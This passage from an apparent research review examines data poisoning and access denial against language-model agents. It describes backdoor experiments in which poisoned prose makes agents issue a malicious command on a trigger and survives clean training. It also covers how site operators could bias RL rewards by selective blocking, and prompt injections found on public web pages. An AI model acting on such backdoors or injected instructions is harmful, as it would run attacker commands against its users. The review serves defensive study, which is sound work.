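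The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Each model then went through three training stages without poisoned data: imitation training on a mixture of general and command-line examples, DPO on safety preferences, and GRPO on 200 command-line tasks.

Researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string that the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it, as in prompt injection. The other is ordinary text, a type of file path that would occur naturally on a chosen company's computers, so the attacker does not need to do anything once the agent is in use.

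They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an agent sees the trigger and issues the command. Others stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a technical note. The next table shows results for the prose documents. The last column gives the success rate for a single attempt. In the other columns, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

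| Trigger | Model size | After pretraining | After imitation | After DPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary text | 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
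| Rare string | 4B | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean training often made the attack visible rather than removing it. A pretrained model seldom issues commands before it is trained to act as an agent. Imitation training taught it the format, and the planted behaviour then appeared in that format. DPO and GRPO changed little afterwards. The GRPO stage was small and used single-turn tasks, so a long run with many tools might have a different effect.

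Prose worked much better than imitated conversations. With the ordinary trigger and the largest model, the success rate after GRPO was 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a learned pattern of reply but not a learned "fact", because none of the clean examples contradict the fact. Prose is also harder to filter out because it has no transcript format for a defender to search for.

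In control tests, models trained without the poison never issued the command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent. Poisoning did not change general ability. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

The figures varied considerably between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, they ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs after GRPO. On average, the figures rose consistently with model size, but the experiments covered only three sizes, all far smaller than commercial models.

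This attack also needed far more text than the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, in their lowest-dose run, while the main experiments would have used about half a million documents of the same length. In that single low-dose run, which used the rare trigger, the finished agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. They did not try smaller doses with the ordinary trigger, which might need less. The 250-document result therefore does not show how many documents it takes to plant an agent action that survives later training.

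Could an outsider supply half a million documents? Hu and colleagues mixed the poison into the dataset themselves and assumed that it could get there through a web crawl. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, equal to about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. That would exceed the 0.1% used here. It is an estimate of opportunity, though, and the poisoned text would still have to pass whatever filtering the developer applies. (Injected pages do already exist on the public web, as a later section describes.)

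### Poisoned live pages during reinforcement learning

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no experiment in which someone poisons live pages while a language model trains on them by reinforcement learning, though such work may exist elsewhere. Among the closest published experiments, Guo and colleagues poisoned the tasks in a reinforcement learning run, but their models answered questions without visiting pages. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a hostile simulator that plants a backdoor in a control agent without altering or even seeing its rewards, and reports that the backdoor carried over to a physical robot. That attacker's position is much like a website operator's, but the agents were not language models.

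*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to preference-data poisoning because it uses no outside preference labels. This argument does not extend to web pages and tool output, which an outsider can alter without supplying a label.

The results from imitation training do not carry over directly to GRPO either. A student that imitates recorded sessions learns every action in them, including the leak, whereas GRPO reinforces the leak only if it appears in a rollout and that rollout outscores the others in its group.

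The first condition looks easy to meet. Before any fine-tuning, the student models in *Malice in Agentland* followed the injected instructions in 17% of tool-use tasks and 41% of web tasks. If attempts were independent, at least one rollout in a group of five would follow them about 61% of the time on tool-use tasks and 93% on web tasks.

Whether the second condition holds depends on what the page does. If following the instructions has no effect on the task, rollouts with and without the leak earn the same reward on average, so GRPO does not consistently favour either. If following them uses up steps and some rollouts run out of time, training would discourage it. But if the site works properly only for agents that comply, GRPO will reinforce compliance, much as it did with Guo and colleagues' poisoned tasks.

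The ServiceNow team had a compromised tool and a GRPO run on the same benchmark, which is most of what such an experiment needs. But it kept the GRPO tasks clean to test whether training on them would remove the backdoor.

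## Training runs in which the environment failed or was blocked

An environment can spoil a training run without being attacked. Servers crash, disks fill up and websites block bots, and the developer must then decide how to handle the interrupted rollout. Most published evidence on access denial in language-model training comes from such incidents and from a few experiments in which researchers made tools fail at random. No adversary chose when or where these faults occurred, so they are an imperfect guide to a deliberate attack.

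### Faults that researchers caused on purpose

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark that simulates a travel agency. The agent searches a local database with six tools and writes an itinerary that must fit the customer's budget and preferences. In one experiment, the team used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model while each tool call had a fixed probability, between 0% and 10%, of failing and returning a message that the tool was unavailable. The team then tested every version with working tools, so any difference in scores came from what the model had learned.

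At failure rates of up to 5%, the model's final success rate changed only slightly. At 10%, the model learned more slowly and less steadily, and all its test scores fell noticeably. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of useful rewards, because frequent faults keep the agent from completing tasks it could learn from.

These rates refer to single calls, and each one touches a much larger share of rollouts. If faults strike independently with probability f, the chance that a rollout of n calls contains at least one fault is

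1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The successful demonstrations that the team collected before reinforcement learning averaged 9.2 tool calls. In rollouts of that length, if each call had an independent 5% chance of failing, about 38% of rollouts would have at least one failed call. At a 10% chance, about 62% would.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test with a much lower fault probability of 0.5% per interaction. The faults affected about 8.98% of rollouts, enough to change the validation curves visibly. This implies that a typical rollout had about 19 interactions (ln(1 − 0.0898) / ln(1 − 0.005) ≈ 18.8). At the same probability, faults would affect 5% of rollouts with 10 interactions, 22% with 50 and 39% with 100. A sandbox that looks reliable on short tasks can therefore disrupt a large part of a training run on long ones.

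The travel agent tolerated faults in more than a third of its rollouts, while faults in fewer than a tenth disturbed the other run. The kind of fault probably explains much of the difference. The travel agent received a truthful message, the database stayed intact, and the agent could call the tool again. Zhou and colleagues are concerned with faults that destroy completed work or leave the sandbox in a state that no longer matches what the model has read.

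Faults also waste time, because developers usually restart the rollout when the environment breaks. Zhou and colleagues measured a median rollout time of 460.8 seconds. If 1% of the agent's actions fail, rollouts can take 48.7% longer.

*Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who cannot change rewards but can delay them for a limited time. The victims used Q-learning, which credits each reward to the action just before it, so a late reward is credited to the wrong action. Even crude delays made the learner perform badly. Steering it to a chosen policy was harder but often succeeded, and the learner remained vulnerable even when rewards had to arrive in their original order. A language-model agent that receives one reward per finished rollout is less exposed to this error, because the developer's system can match each reward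 to its rollout. A delay is more likely to stall the run or make the system treat the rollout as failed.

### What training teams found in their own systems

Environment faults can be hard to recognise. While training an earlier coding model, the KwaiKAT team saw frequent training collapses and slowly rising rewards (*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). The team blamed the learning algorithm, adjusted its settings and tried new variants. A later audit of sampled rollouts showed that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

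Two faults accounted for most of the damage:

- The machines that hosted the sandboxes had to store very large software images. Their disks were about 95% full at peak times, and the constant clean-up slowed the sandboxes until some timed out. These timeouts invalidated 6% to 7% of rollouts.
- Some settings that the team's framework applied at start-up overrode those of the system. The verifiers then read the wrong values and gave wrong verdicts on 6% to 7% of samples, which in effect reversed the reward.

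In the worst cases, a single sandbox error left the next 40 or so observations empty. The team began deleting unneeded images sooner and corrected the settings, which brought each of the two main faults below 1%. The overall error rate fell from about 16% to under 2%, and training collapses became about a tenth as frequent. The team fixed many things over the same period, so the contribution of each fix is unknown.

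The wrong verdicts were probably more harmful than the timeouts, because a reversed reward looks like any other, while a timed-out rollout is often recognisable. If 6.5% of verdicts are wrong and the errors are independent, about 42% of GRPO groups of eight contain at least one. The calculation differs for the KwaiKAT team's later model, which the team trained with PPO. Unlike an attacker's false verdicts, random errors do not favour any particular method, but they may have contributed to the collapses.

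Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) report an even larger effect in *Explore More, Drift Less*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications in which the agent writes and runs Python code. Tests then check whether the applications ended up in the right state. Before the team stabilised its servers, training runs stopped improving at about 47% of tasks completed. Afterwards, comparable training recipes reached 73 to 74% under the same evaluation.

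That gap of 26 to 27 points is larger than the effect of any training choice the team tested. The most damaging of these, splitting each batch of rollouts into two successive updates, lowered performance by 17.4 points. The servers kept running, and Pu and colleagues describe the problem as silent corruption of the environment, so the developer saw a model that still learned, but less than it could have.

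To stabilise the servers, the team limited the memory of each server process, replaced unhealthy processes automatically, isolated concurrent rollouts from each other and added fault quarantine. The team cannot tell whether the improvement came from fewer false failures or fewer lost rollouts. The comparison is also between similar recipes, not identical ones, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

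### Overload without an attacker

A training run can also block its own access to environments. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that creates sandboxes for reinforcement learning at Amazon. In two weeks, the service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs of coding agents. One group of runs requested an average of 1.8 new sandboxes per second, but requested 132 in a single second when two runs started together.

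Every new sandbox depends on shared services that approve the request, choose a machine and assign a network address. These services can fail even when plenty of computing capacity is free. In one group of 39 runs, 12 had problems at the approval stage, and only 69.5% of all recorded attempts to start a session obtained a sandbox. Each retry counts as a new attempt, which makes failures look more numerous. The other 27 runs obtained a sandbox in 99.7% of attempts. In another case, an evaluation that sent requests without any limit disrupted approval for the team's own work and for other jobs on the same machines.

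The obvious remedy is to try again, but retries add traffic to a service that is already overloaded. Yan and colleagues tested this on agent-sandbox, an open-source alternative to their own system, by sending it 10,000 requests at once:

| Client behaviour | Usable sandboxes out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Default settings | 1,124 |
| Failed requests retried | 6,459 |
| Requests spread over time and failed ones retried | 10,000 |

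Most of these configurations ran only once. In another test, abandoned requests made the problem worse because a sandbox could start after its caller had given up. At the peak of that test, running sandboxes outnumbered agents by at least 4,181.

A moderate delay matters much less. In the runs that Yan and colleagues traced, the learner spent at most 0.9% of its time waiting for agents' sandboxes, since it can update the model on finished rollouts while others are still waiting. Keeping spare sandboxes ready cut the wait for a grading sandbox from about 6 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but the team could not establish that this made steady training any faster. An attacker who only slows sandbox creation by a few seconds would probably achieve little, while one who makes the approval stage fail could stop many runs at once.

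Losing internet access can also change rewards. Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference patches, the known correct solutions to a set of software-repair tasks, under several conditions. The verdict on 15 of them changed with the conditions, and for 11 of these it changed when the sandbox could not send traffic to the internet. Since the patches are correct, the change was presumably from pass to fail. A blocked connection can therefore make the reward wrong on about 2% of these tasks. An attacker could exploit this by making an outside service unreachable during grading, without touching the verifier.

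### What to do with a crashed rollout

Pu and colleagues separate failures caused by the agent from those caused by the server. An agent that writes an infinite loop or uses up its own memory gets a reward of 0, the same as for a wrong answer. If the server kills a process because a different rollout used too much memory, or if a server process dies, the system drops the affected rollout. The timing of the drop matters because GRPO compares each reward with the rest of its group.

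Suppose a group has eight rollouts. Four succeed, two fail because the model made mistakes, and two crash because of the server. For a group of n rollouts with k successes, the formula for the advantage simplifies to

success: +√((n − k)/k)  failure: −√(k/(n − k)).

If the two crashes count as failures, there are n = 8 rollouts and k = 4 successes, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. If the developer quarantines the crashed rollouts before scoring, n falls to 6 and the advantages become √(2/4) ≈ +0.71 and −√(4/2) ≈ −1.41. Some systems may instead score all eight rollouts and then mask the crashed ones, which keeps the crashes out of the weight update but still counts them in the average.

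| Treatment of the two crashes | Each success | Each real failure | Each crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Dropped before scoring | +0.71 | −1.41 | no effect |
| Scored as failures, then masked | +1.00 | −1.00 | no effect |

Scoring the crashes as failures teaches the model to avoid whatever it was doing when the server broke, even though it may have been doing the right thing. Half of the penalty in the group falls on rollouts in which the model did nothing wrong, and the two real mistakes receive a weaker penalty than they should.

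If crashes occur at random, counting them as failures does not change which approach looks best, but it shrinks the measured differences. With a crash rate of 25%, approaches that succeed 80% and 40% of the time appear to succeed 60% and 30% of the time. But crashes seldom affect all approaches equally. At a crash rate of 0.5% per interaction, a rollout with 50 interactions is more than four times as likely to crash as one with 10. The model would therefore learn to stop early, even on hard tasks that need long attempts.

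When rollouts with environment faults are removed before scoring, each remaining rollout is compared only with the model's other attempts in a working environment. If two of eight rollouts are removed and four of the remaining six succeed, the average success rate is two-thirds instead of one-half, so each success is closer to the average and each failure is further below it.

Masking after scoring keeps crashed rollouts out of the update, but their zeros still pull the group's average down from 0.67 to 0.5. The remaining advantages should sum to zero but instead sum to +2, so the update reinforces the model's successes too strongly and penalizes its mistakes too weakly. If the crashes are unrelated to the model's behaviour, the error largely averages out over many groups, though the updates are noisier. Wu and colleagues deliberately use this order for rollouts that exceed the length limit,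 leaving them out of the update but keeping them in the group's average. This makes sense there because the model itself wrote too much.

The choice between quarantining crashed rollouts and counting them as failures matters most once the model is good at a task. Suppose six rollouts succeed and two crash. Quarantine leaves six equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. If the crashes count as failures, each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and each crash −1.73, and the group's update comes entirely from server noise. A single crash gets a larger negative advantage in a larger group. Pu and colleagues used groups of 32, where one crash among 31 successes would have an advantage of −5.57. With a crash rate of only 2%, nearly half of such groups would contain at least one crash.

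Late in Pu and colleagues' training, the model's reward exceeded 0.99, and groups in which every rollout succeeded were the most common. False failures would have been a large part of what the model still learned from if the team had not dropped them. Learning from such failures may explain why earlier runs stopped improving, although the team did not test this.

Quarantining crashed rollouts leaves smaller groups, which are less likely to contain both successes and failures. A task that the model solves 5% of the time produces a mixed group about 34% of the time with eight rollouts, but only 26% of the time with six. Frequent crashes therefore slow learning on the hardest tasks even if the developer identifies every crash correctly.

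The weak point is distinguishing server faults from faults the agent caused. Pu and colleagues call their rule a heuristic, since an agent that runs arbitrary code can cause nearly any fault that the servers can. If the system classifies a crash the agent caused as a server fault, the agent escapes a deserved penalty and its results look better than they are. The opposite mistake penalises the agent for a server fault. The team did not record how many rollouts it dropped or retrain with those rollouts scored as failures, so the rule's effect on the outcome is unknown.

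A mistake of the second kind can do more harm in some set-ups. When the same team trained a model on software repair, it gave −0.2 to attempts that ended in a crash, a timeout or no usable patch, and 0 to patches that failed the tests. In a group with four successes, two failed patches and two crashes, the crashes get an advantage of −1.17 and the failed patches −0.81. A server fault misclassified as a crash would therefore receive a larger penalty than a wrong patch.

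Quarantine also catches only faults that the system detects. The out-of-memory error that Zhou and colleagues injected looked like an ordinary result to the model, and the empty observations that the KwaiKAT team found did not necessarily end the rollout. Such a rollout still receives a reward, usually a low one, which the update treats as genuine.

### Retries, caches and skipped websites

Developers who train agents on live websites cannot repair the servers, so they have to work around failures and blocks. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a research agent on a real search engine and real web pages, where they faced request limits and sites that resist automated reading. Their system retried failed requests and reused stored search results for identical queries made within a set period.

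Caching earlier results also changes the risk of poisoning. If an attacker alters a page after it is cached, the agent still sees the clean version. But if the page was already poisoned, every rollout that repeats the query receives the poisoned version until the cached copy expires.

Yang and colleagues had to handle pop-ups, redirects, bot detection and network failures on the websites their browser agent visited. Their system retries failed page loads and sets separate time limits for start-up, actions and screenshots. It records why each rollout ended, for instance because the agent finished, ran out of steps, produced malformed commands or lost its sandbox. It also logs response times, memory use and error messages so the team can later check whether a low reward came from the agent or the site.

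Repeating a page load is fairly safe, but repeating an action is riskier, since a click that appears to have failed may have gone through, and a second click might then order the same item twice. Zhou and colleagues give the same warning about commands in a sandbox. After an interruption, the system may not know whether the command had no effect, finished, or stopped halfway. Yan and colleagues therefore send each command only once.

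Zhou and colleagues' system saves the sandbox's files and the state of its running programs after an action finishes, while the model is writing its next response. After a failure, the system restores the sandbox and the model's context to the same point. In their tests, this made recovery from environment failures 1.5 to 3.5 times faster. The method covers only changes inside the sandbox, so it could not undo an order placed on a live website.

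Yang and colleagues' system can skip sites on a list of unreachable ones, but the list depends on diagnosing each failure. The system also discards groups of rollouts with equal rewards, which requires no diagnosis and, the team notes, also removes groups dominated by environment failures. If a site refuses all five rollouts in a group, they all receive zero reward and the group is excluded from the update. If it refuses only two or three, the rewards are mixed, so the group passes the filter and the outcome depends on whether the system recognises the refusals.

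Access problems persisted despite these measures. The team examined 100 failed attempts by the finished model and attributed 51 to access and environment issues, 27 to reasoning errors, 13 to problems with reading or operating the page, and 9 to flawed tasks or verdicts. For its main tests, the team had to use a commercial browser service that solves the puzzles websites use to detect bots.

Training also led the model to reason more often about what was blocking its progress. The share of steps with such reasoning rose from 14.2% to 23.7%, and the average length of those steps rose from 273 to 440 tokens. The team detected these passages by searching for characteristic words, so the figures are approximate. They suggest that the model learned to examine obstacles more closely, but the obstacles may include ordinary pop-ups as well as refusals by the site.

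### When a website blocks selectively

An attacker can concentrate faults on one tool instead of spreading them evenly, as chance tends to do. In the TravelPlanner experiment, every tool failed 5% of the time. If the agent uses its six tools about equally, an attacker could cause the same total number of failures by making one tool fail 30% of the time. The experiment shows that the model tolerates a 5% failure rate across all tools, but not how it would perform if one tool failed 30% of the time.

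Fayolle showed that websites can single out agents, and many sites already refuse AI crawlers (see the next section). A site that blocks selectively sometimes admits the agent and sometimes refuses it, perhaps depending on the topic, the time or what the agent has just done. The analysis below is reasoning from GRPO's formula, not an experimental result.

The group of eight in the earlier example could consist of four rollouts that use a site that always leads to success when it is available, and four that use a weaker source that leads to success half the time. If the site blocks two of its four rollouts, the group has the same four successes, two real failures and two blocked rollouts as before. If the blocked rollouts count as failures, both sources have two successes and two failures, so each has an average advantage of zero and training on this group does not favor the better source.

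If the developer drops the blocked rollouts before scoring, the site's two remaining rollouts average +0.71 and the four from the weaker source average −0.35. The model correctly learns to prefer the site, though from half as many examples.

A higher rate of blocking can reverse the preference. Suppose the site leads to success 80% of the time and the alternative 50%. If blocked rollouts are scored as failures, the site looks worse once it refuses more than 37.5% of visits. An operator who wants to keep an agent away from certain pages could therefore do so by blocking visits, without falsifying anything. Learning to avoid the site may even be useful, because a source that refuses most visits is a poor one for a deployed agent. It would be a mistake only if the deployed agent will have access that the training system lacked.

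Dropping blocked rollouts has the opposite weakness, because a site that refuses every visit disappears from training. If the site's operator refuses only requests about one subject, the model gets no practice on that subject. This gap does not show up in the average reward, which may even rise because the missing tasks are left out of the average. Pu and colleagues did not count dropped rollouts, so such a gap could have gone unnoticed in a system like theirs.

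A developer who keeps sampling until a batch is full, as Yang and colleagues do, also has to run replacement attempts. If a site blocks a share s of tasks and these yield no useful groups, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − s) times as many attempts. *WebHarbor* found 38% of tasks blocked in one benchmark, and at that share filling the batch would take about 1.6 times as many attempts.

A list of sites to avoid could prolong the effect of a brief attack. Someone who overloads a competitor's website for an hour might get it onto the list, and the system would keep avoiding it after it recovered. How long the effect lasts depends on whether the developer removes old entries or tests the sites again.

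Fault quarantine also lets a site operator distort the comparison between sources. Random refusals leave the site's apparent success rate at 80%, because the dropped rollouts would have included successes and failures in the usual proportion. But an operator could return a server error only when the agent is about to succeed. The system would classify these errors as infrastructure faults and drop those rollouts while keeping the failures, which would lower the site's apparent success rate.

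This takes more effort than exploiting a system that scores refusals as failures. To make the site look worse than the 50% alternative, the operator would have to interrupt more than 75% of the would-be successes, or 60% of all visits. If refusals counted as failures, the thresholds would be 37.5% and 30%. The operator would also have to guess which attempts are going well, which is easy when the task ends with a purchase on the operator's site but much harder when the agent only reads a page there and answers elsewhere.

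## Blocking and poisoning observed outside the laboratory

In the experiments described so far, researchers carried out the attacks or caused the faults themselves. On the public web, many site owners block automated visitors for their own reasons, and a much smaller number publish text meant to mislead AI systems. The effect on training is hard to establish, because only the developer can see what data entered a run and how it affected the model.

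### Requests not to crawl

A crawler is a program that copies web pages in bulk. Site owners who want to keep crawlers away usually start with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may read which parts of a site. The file can name individual crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Crawlers obey it voluntarily, as Calvano (2025) points out in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, so it can't block them by itself.

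Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in August and September 2025. They found that 10.6% of the sites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.1% fully blocked ClaudeBot, while 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Only 55.6% of the sites had a robots.txt file, so the share blocking GPTBot rises to about 19% if sites without a file are left out.

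In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the share of pages blocking OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, rose after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that it would respect robots.txt. The shares blocking newer AI crawlers rose after those crawlers launched, while the share blocking Google's search crawler stayed flat. Popular sites are more likely to block GPTBot, and 25.2% of the top thousand do. The share is 34.2% among news outlets and 4.0% among shops.

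Newer counts vary widely. StackFox's *Who's Blocking AI?* (2026) examined popular sites in January and February 2026. HasData, which sells web-scraping services, separates publishers from the wider web in its *AI Crawler Block Index*. The press-standards body IPTC describes its sample only as "crawled sites" in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*.

| Survey | Sites | GPTBot disallowed | ClaudeBot disallowed |
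|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | top million, 2025 | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| StackFox, January 2026 | 10,000 top sites | 15% | 13% |
| StackFox, February 2026 | 7,636 top sites | 17% | 15% |
| HasData | top 10,000 | 7.9% | not given here |
| HasData | publishers | 50.5% | not given here |
| IPTC | not described | 38.1% | 37.5% |

These figures do not show that blocking has increased since 2025. StackFox's numbers lie between the 13.4% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for the top 100,000 sites and the 25.2% they found for the top thousand, so they may only reflect the popularity of the sites it chose. Its two samples also differ in size. The gap between publishers and other sites is more reliable because it appears in every survey that measures it. In Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), also from a scraping company, 64% of newspaper sites have a rule that refuses access to at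 least one named AI crawler.

### Blocking by default

Network providers can enforce a site owner's preference not to be crawled by blocking crawlers. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, announced on 1 July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they had permission or paid. It called itself the first infrastructure provider to do this (Cloudflare, 2025).

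A year later, in *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced separate controls for three uses of automation. "Search" covers building an index, "training" covers collecting content to train a model, and "agent" covers software that acts on a person's behalf, including models that operate a browser. Under their plan, a site that blocked training would also have blocked any crawler that collects pages for both search and training, such as Google's. Cloudflare softened this in September 2026. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that sites can now refuse training and still let such crawlers index them for search.

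Cloudflare now recommends that new sites with advertising refuse training and block agents on the pages that carry ads, while its recommended settings for other new sites allow both. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* explains that site owners can ask training crawlers to stay away but have no way to ask agents, so they can only block them.

A model that learns by browsing live sites fits two of these categories, because it operates a browser like an agent while its developer uses the visit for training. Cloudflare's rules for multi-purpose crawlers suggest that its system would block such a model on pages with advertising if it recognised the model, although the rules do not mention reinforcement learning.

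Most of this blocking protects a site's income and is not an attack. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 in which Google's search crawler read about 14 pages for every human visitor it sent back. The ratio was 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI's crawler and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic's. Advertising pays only when a person sees the page, so a site that depends on ads earns nothing from an agent's visit. But whatever the owner's motive, scoring a refusal as a failure trains the model to avoid the site.

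### Refusals that browsers actually meet

Websites enforce the refusal with bot detection. The site, or a provider that handles its traffic, examines how a visitor's browser behaves and what it reports about itself, then blocks or challenges visitors that look automated. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with four browser set-ups. Sites blocked Chromium running without a visible window 15% of the time and the other three set-ups 7% of the time. The researchers attributed 82% of all blocks to bot detection. Block rates were highest on sites behind Cloudflare (37%) and Akamai (26%), so a developer blocked by one provider tends to lose access to many sites at once.

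Blocking may soon become more common, since 46% of the sites looked for browser properties that exist only under automation, far more than the share that blocked anyone. Sites can also treat visitors differently based on how they identify themselves. HasData compares an ordinary browser with one that identifies itself as GPTBot, both from the same network address, to distinguish sites that refuse the crawler from sites that refuse the connection itself.

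None of these studies measures how often sites refuse an agent during training. A robots.txt survey counts the requests that sites address to named crawlers, and Gundelach and colleagues counted single page visits by a measurement program. A training agent makes many visits, fills in forms and returns to the same sites, so either figure might underestimate how often it is refused.

In *AgentHeal*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how web agents react to such refusals by putting the page they needed behind a barrier that retrying could not overcome, such as a login, a paywall, a request limit or a dead link. Average success fell from 89.4% without a barrier to 43.7% with one. Agents wasted steps on retries and often accepted pages that resembled the blocked one but came from another source. This suggests that an attacker could use access denial to aid data poisoning, by making a reliable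 page unavailable and putting poisoned content on a look-alike. However, the study tested agents that had already been trained, and nobody has shown this combination working against a training run.

### Instructions hidden on public pages

Some site owners write instructions to AI systems into their pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 Common Crawl for known phrases of this kind, then reviewed the matches by hand or in groups. They confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two internet-scanning services supplied roughly 3,300 more.

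Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections, contributors such as people posting job advertisements placed 17.6%, and ordinary users placed 1.8% through comments. About 4,000 injections in the full collection were meant to protect content, 3,000 to identify AI visitors and 1,500 to promote someone's reputation. Roughly half of the 2,042 hosts carried the same template, an instruction to repeat a fixed text endlessly. It is meant to make the model produce wasteful output, which some researchers call denial of service.

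In 5,200 trials, 13 models asked to summarise affected pages seldom complied with the instructions in them. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received plain text, and stayed between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Even these low rates could matter in training. If five rollouts all read the page, at least one would comply about 34% of the time at the 8% rate, and about 5% of the time at a 1% rate. But GRPO would normally discourage compliance with an instruction to produce random numbers or endless text, because complying ruins the answer. Complying with an instruction to recommend a product could go unpenalised.

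Google ran a similar search on several versions of the archive and reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Most showed little sophistication, and many looked like pranks or experiments. One page contains text meant to lure AI readers to a second page that streams text forever, which could use up a rollout's time limit. The security company Forcepoint found ten more injections on live pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint classed one as denial of service because it tells the model that the copyright owner forbids answers about the page. Others attempted payment fraud or file deletion. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes Forcepoint as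 saying that templates shared between domains suggest organised tools.

All of these searches start from known phrases, so they miss injections with unfamiliar wording, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media.

### Campaigns to corrupt training data

Other people want the damage to last beyond a single visit. A project called Poison Fountain began in January 2026 to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted text, and Futurism relayed a claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement in which some supporters want to flood the web with misleading machine-written text, and artists use a tool called Nightshade to alter images so that models learn the wrong things from them.

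Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, released in 2025, sends crawlers that ignore a site's no-crawl instructions through a maze of machine-written pages, which wastes their time and helps to identify them. The company said it based the pages on real facts to avoid spreading misinformation.

TechRadar argues that AI companies filter and review data long before a model learns from it, so corrupting a commercial model takes much more than a false paragraph. Khodayari and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections they identified, so a simple text search could remove nearly all of them. But this evidence is partly circular, because the team had used a text search to find the injections.

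Other evidence suggests that unreliable text does get into training data. DFRLab's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports an audit that found material from the pro-Russian Pravda network and the pro-China Glassbridge network in Common Crawl, with further signs that language models had absorbed it. Its presence in the archive alone proves little, since Common Crawl does not try to remove bad pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, a cleaned dataset further along the pipeline. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from sources rated highly factual fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from hyperpartisan right-wing sources rose from 19.3% to 24.8%. FineWeb's filters remove duplicates and page clutter but do not check whether claims are true.

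Blocking may contribute to a shift in training data toward unreliable sources. Among news outlets, 55.4% of those rated highly factual refuse GPTBot, against 3.7% of those with low ratings. If developers respect these refusals, unreliable sources become a larger share of the data even if nobody publishes more falsehoods. Filtering also has to be very thorough to stop a backdoor, since 250 documents were enough to create one in the pretraining experiments.

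Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes how a journalist published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology reporters, and leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Developers do not retrain large models that quickly, so the chatbots probably found the article through live search rather than learning the claim in training. Anyone testing for poisoned training data would need to switch search off.

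TechRadar's objection also applies mainly to stored text, because nobody can review a live page before the model reads it. Developers can filter live pages automatically, but the guardrail models in *Malice in Agentland* often missed injected text even in recorded sessions.

### Products that learned from their users

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversation, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee, then a Microsoft research executive, wrote in *Learning from Tay's Introduction* (2016) that some users had mounted a coordinated attack on a weakness the company had overlooked in testing. Many of the worst messages came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft never published a full account of how Tay worked, and it was not a modern reinforcement-learning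 system. The incident shows how fast a coordinated group can find an unguarded channel, but not how easily users can change a model's weights.

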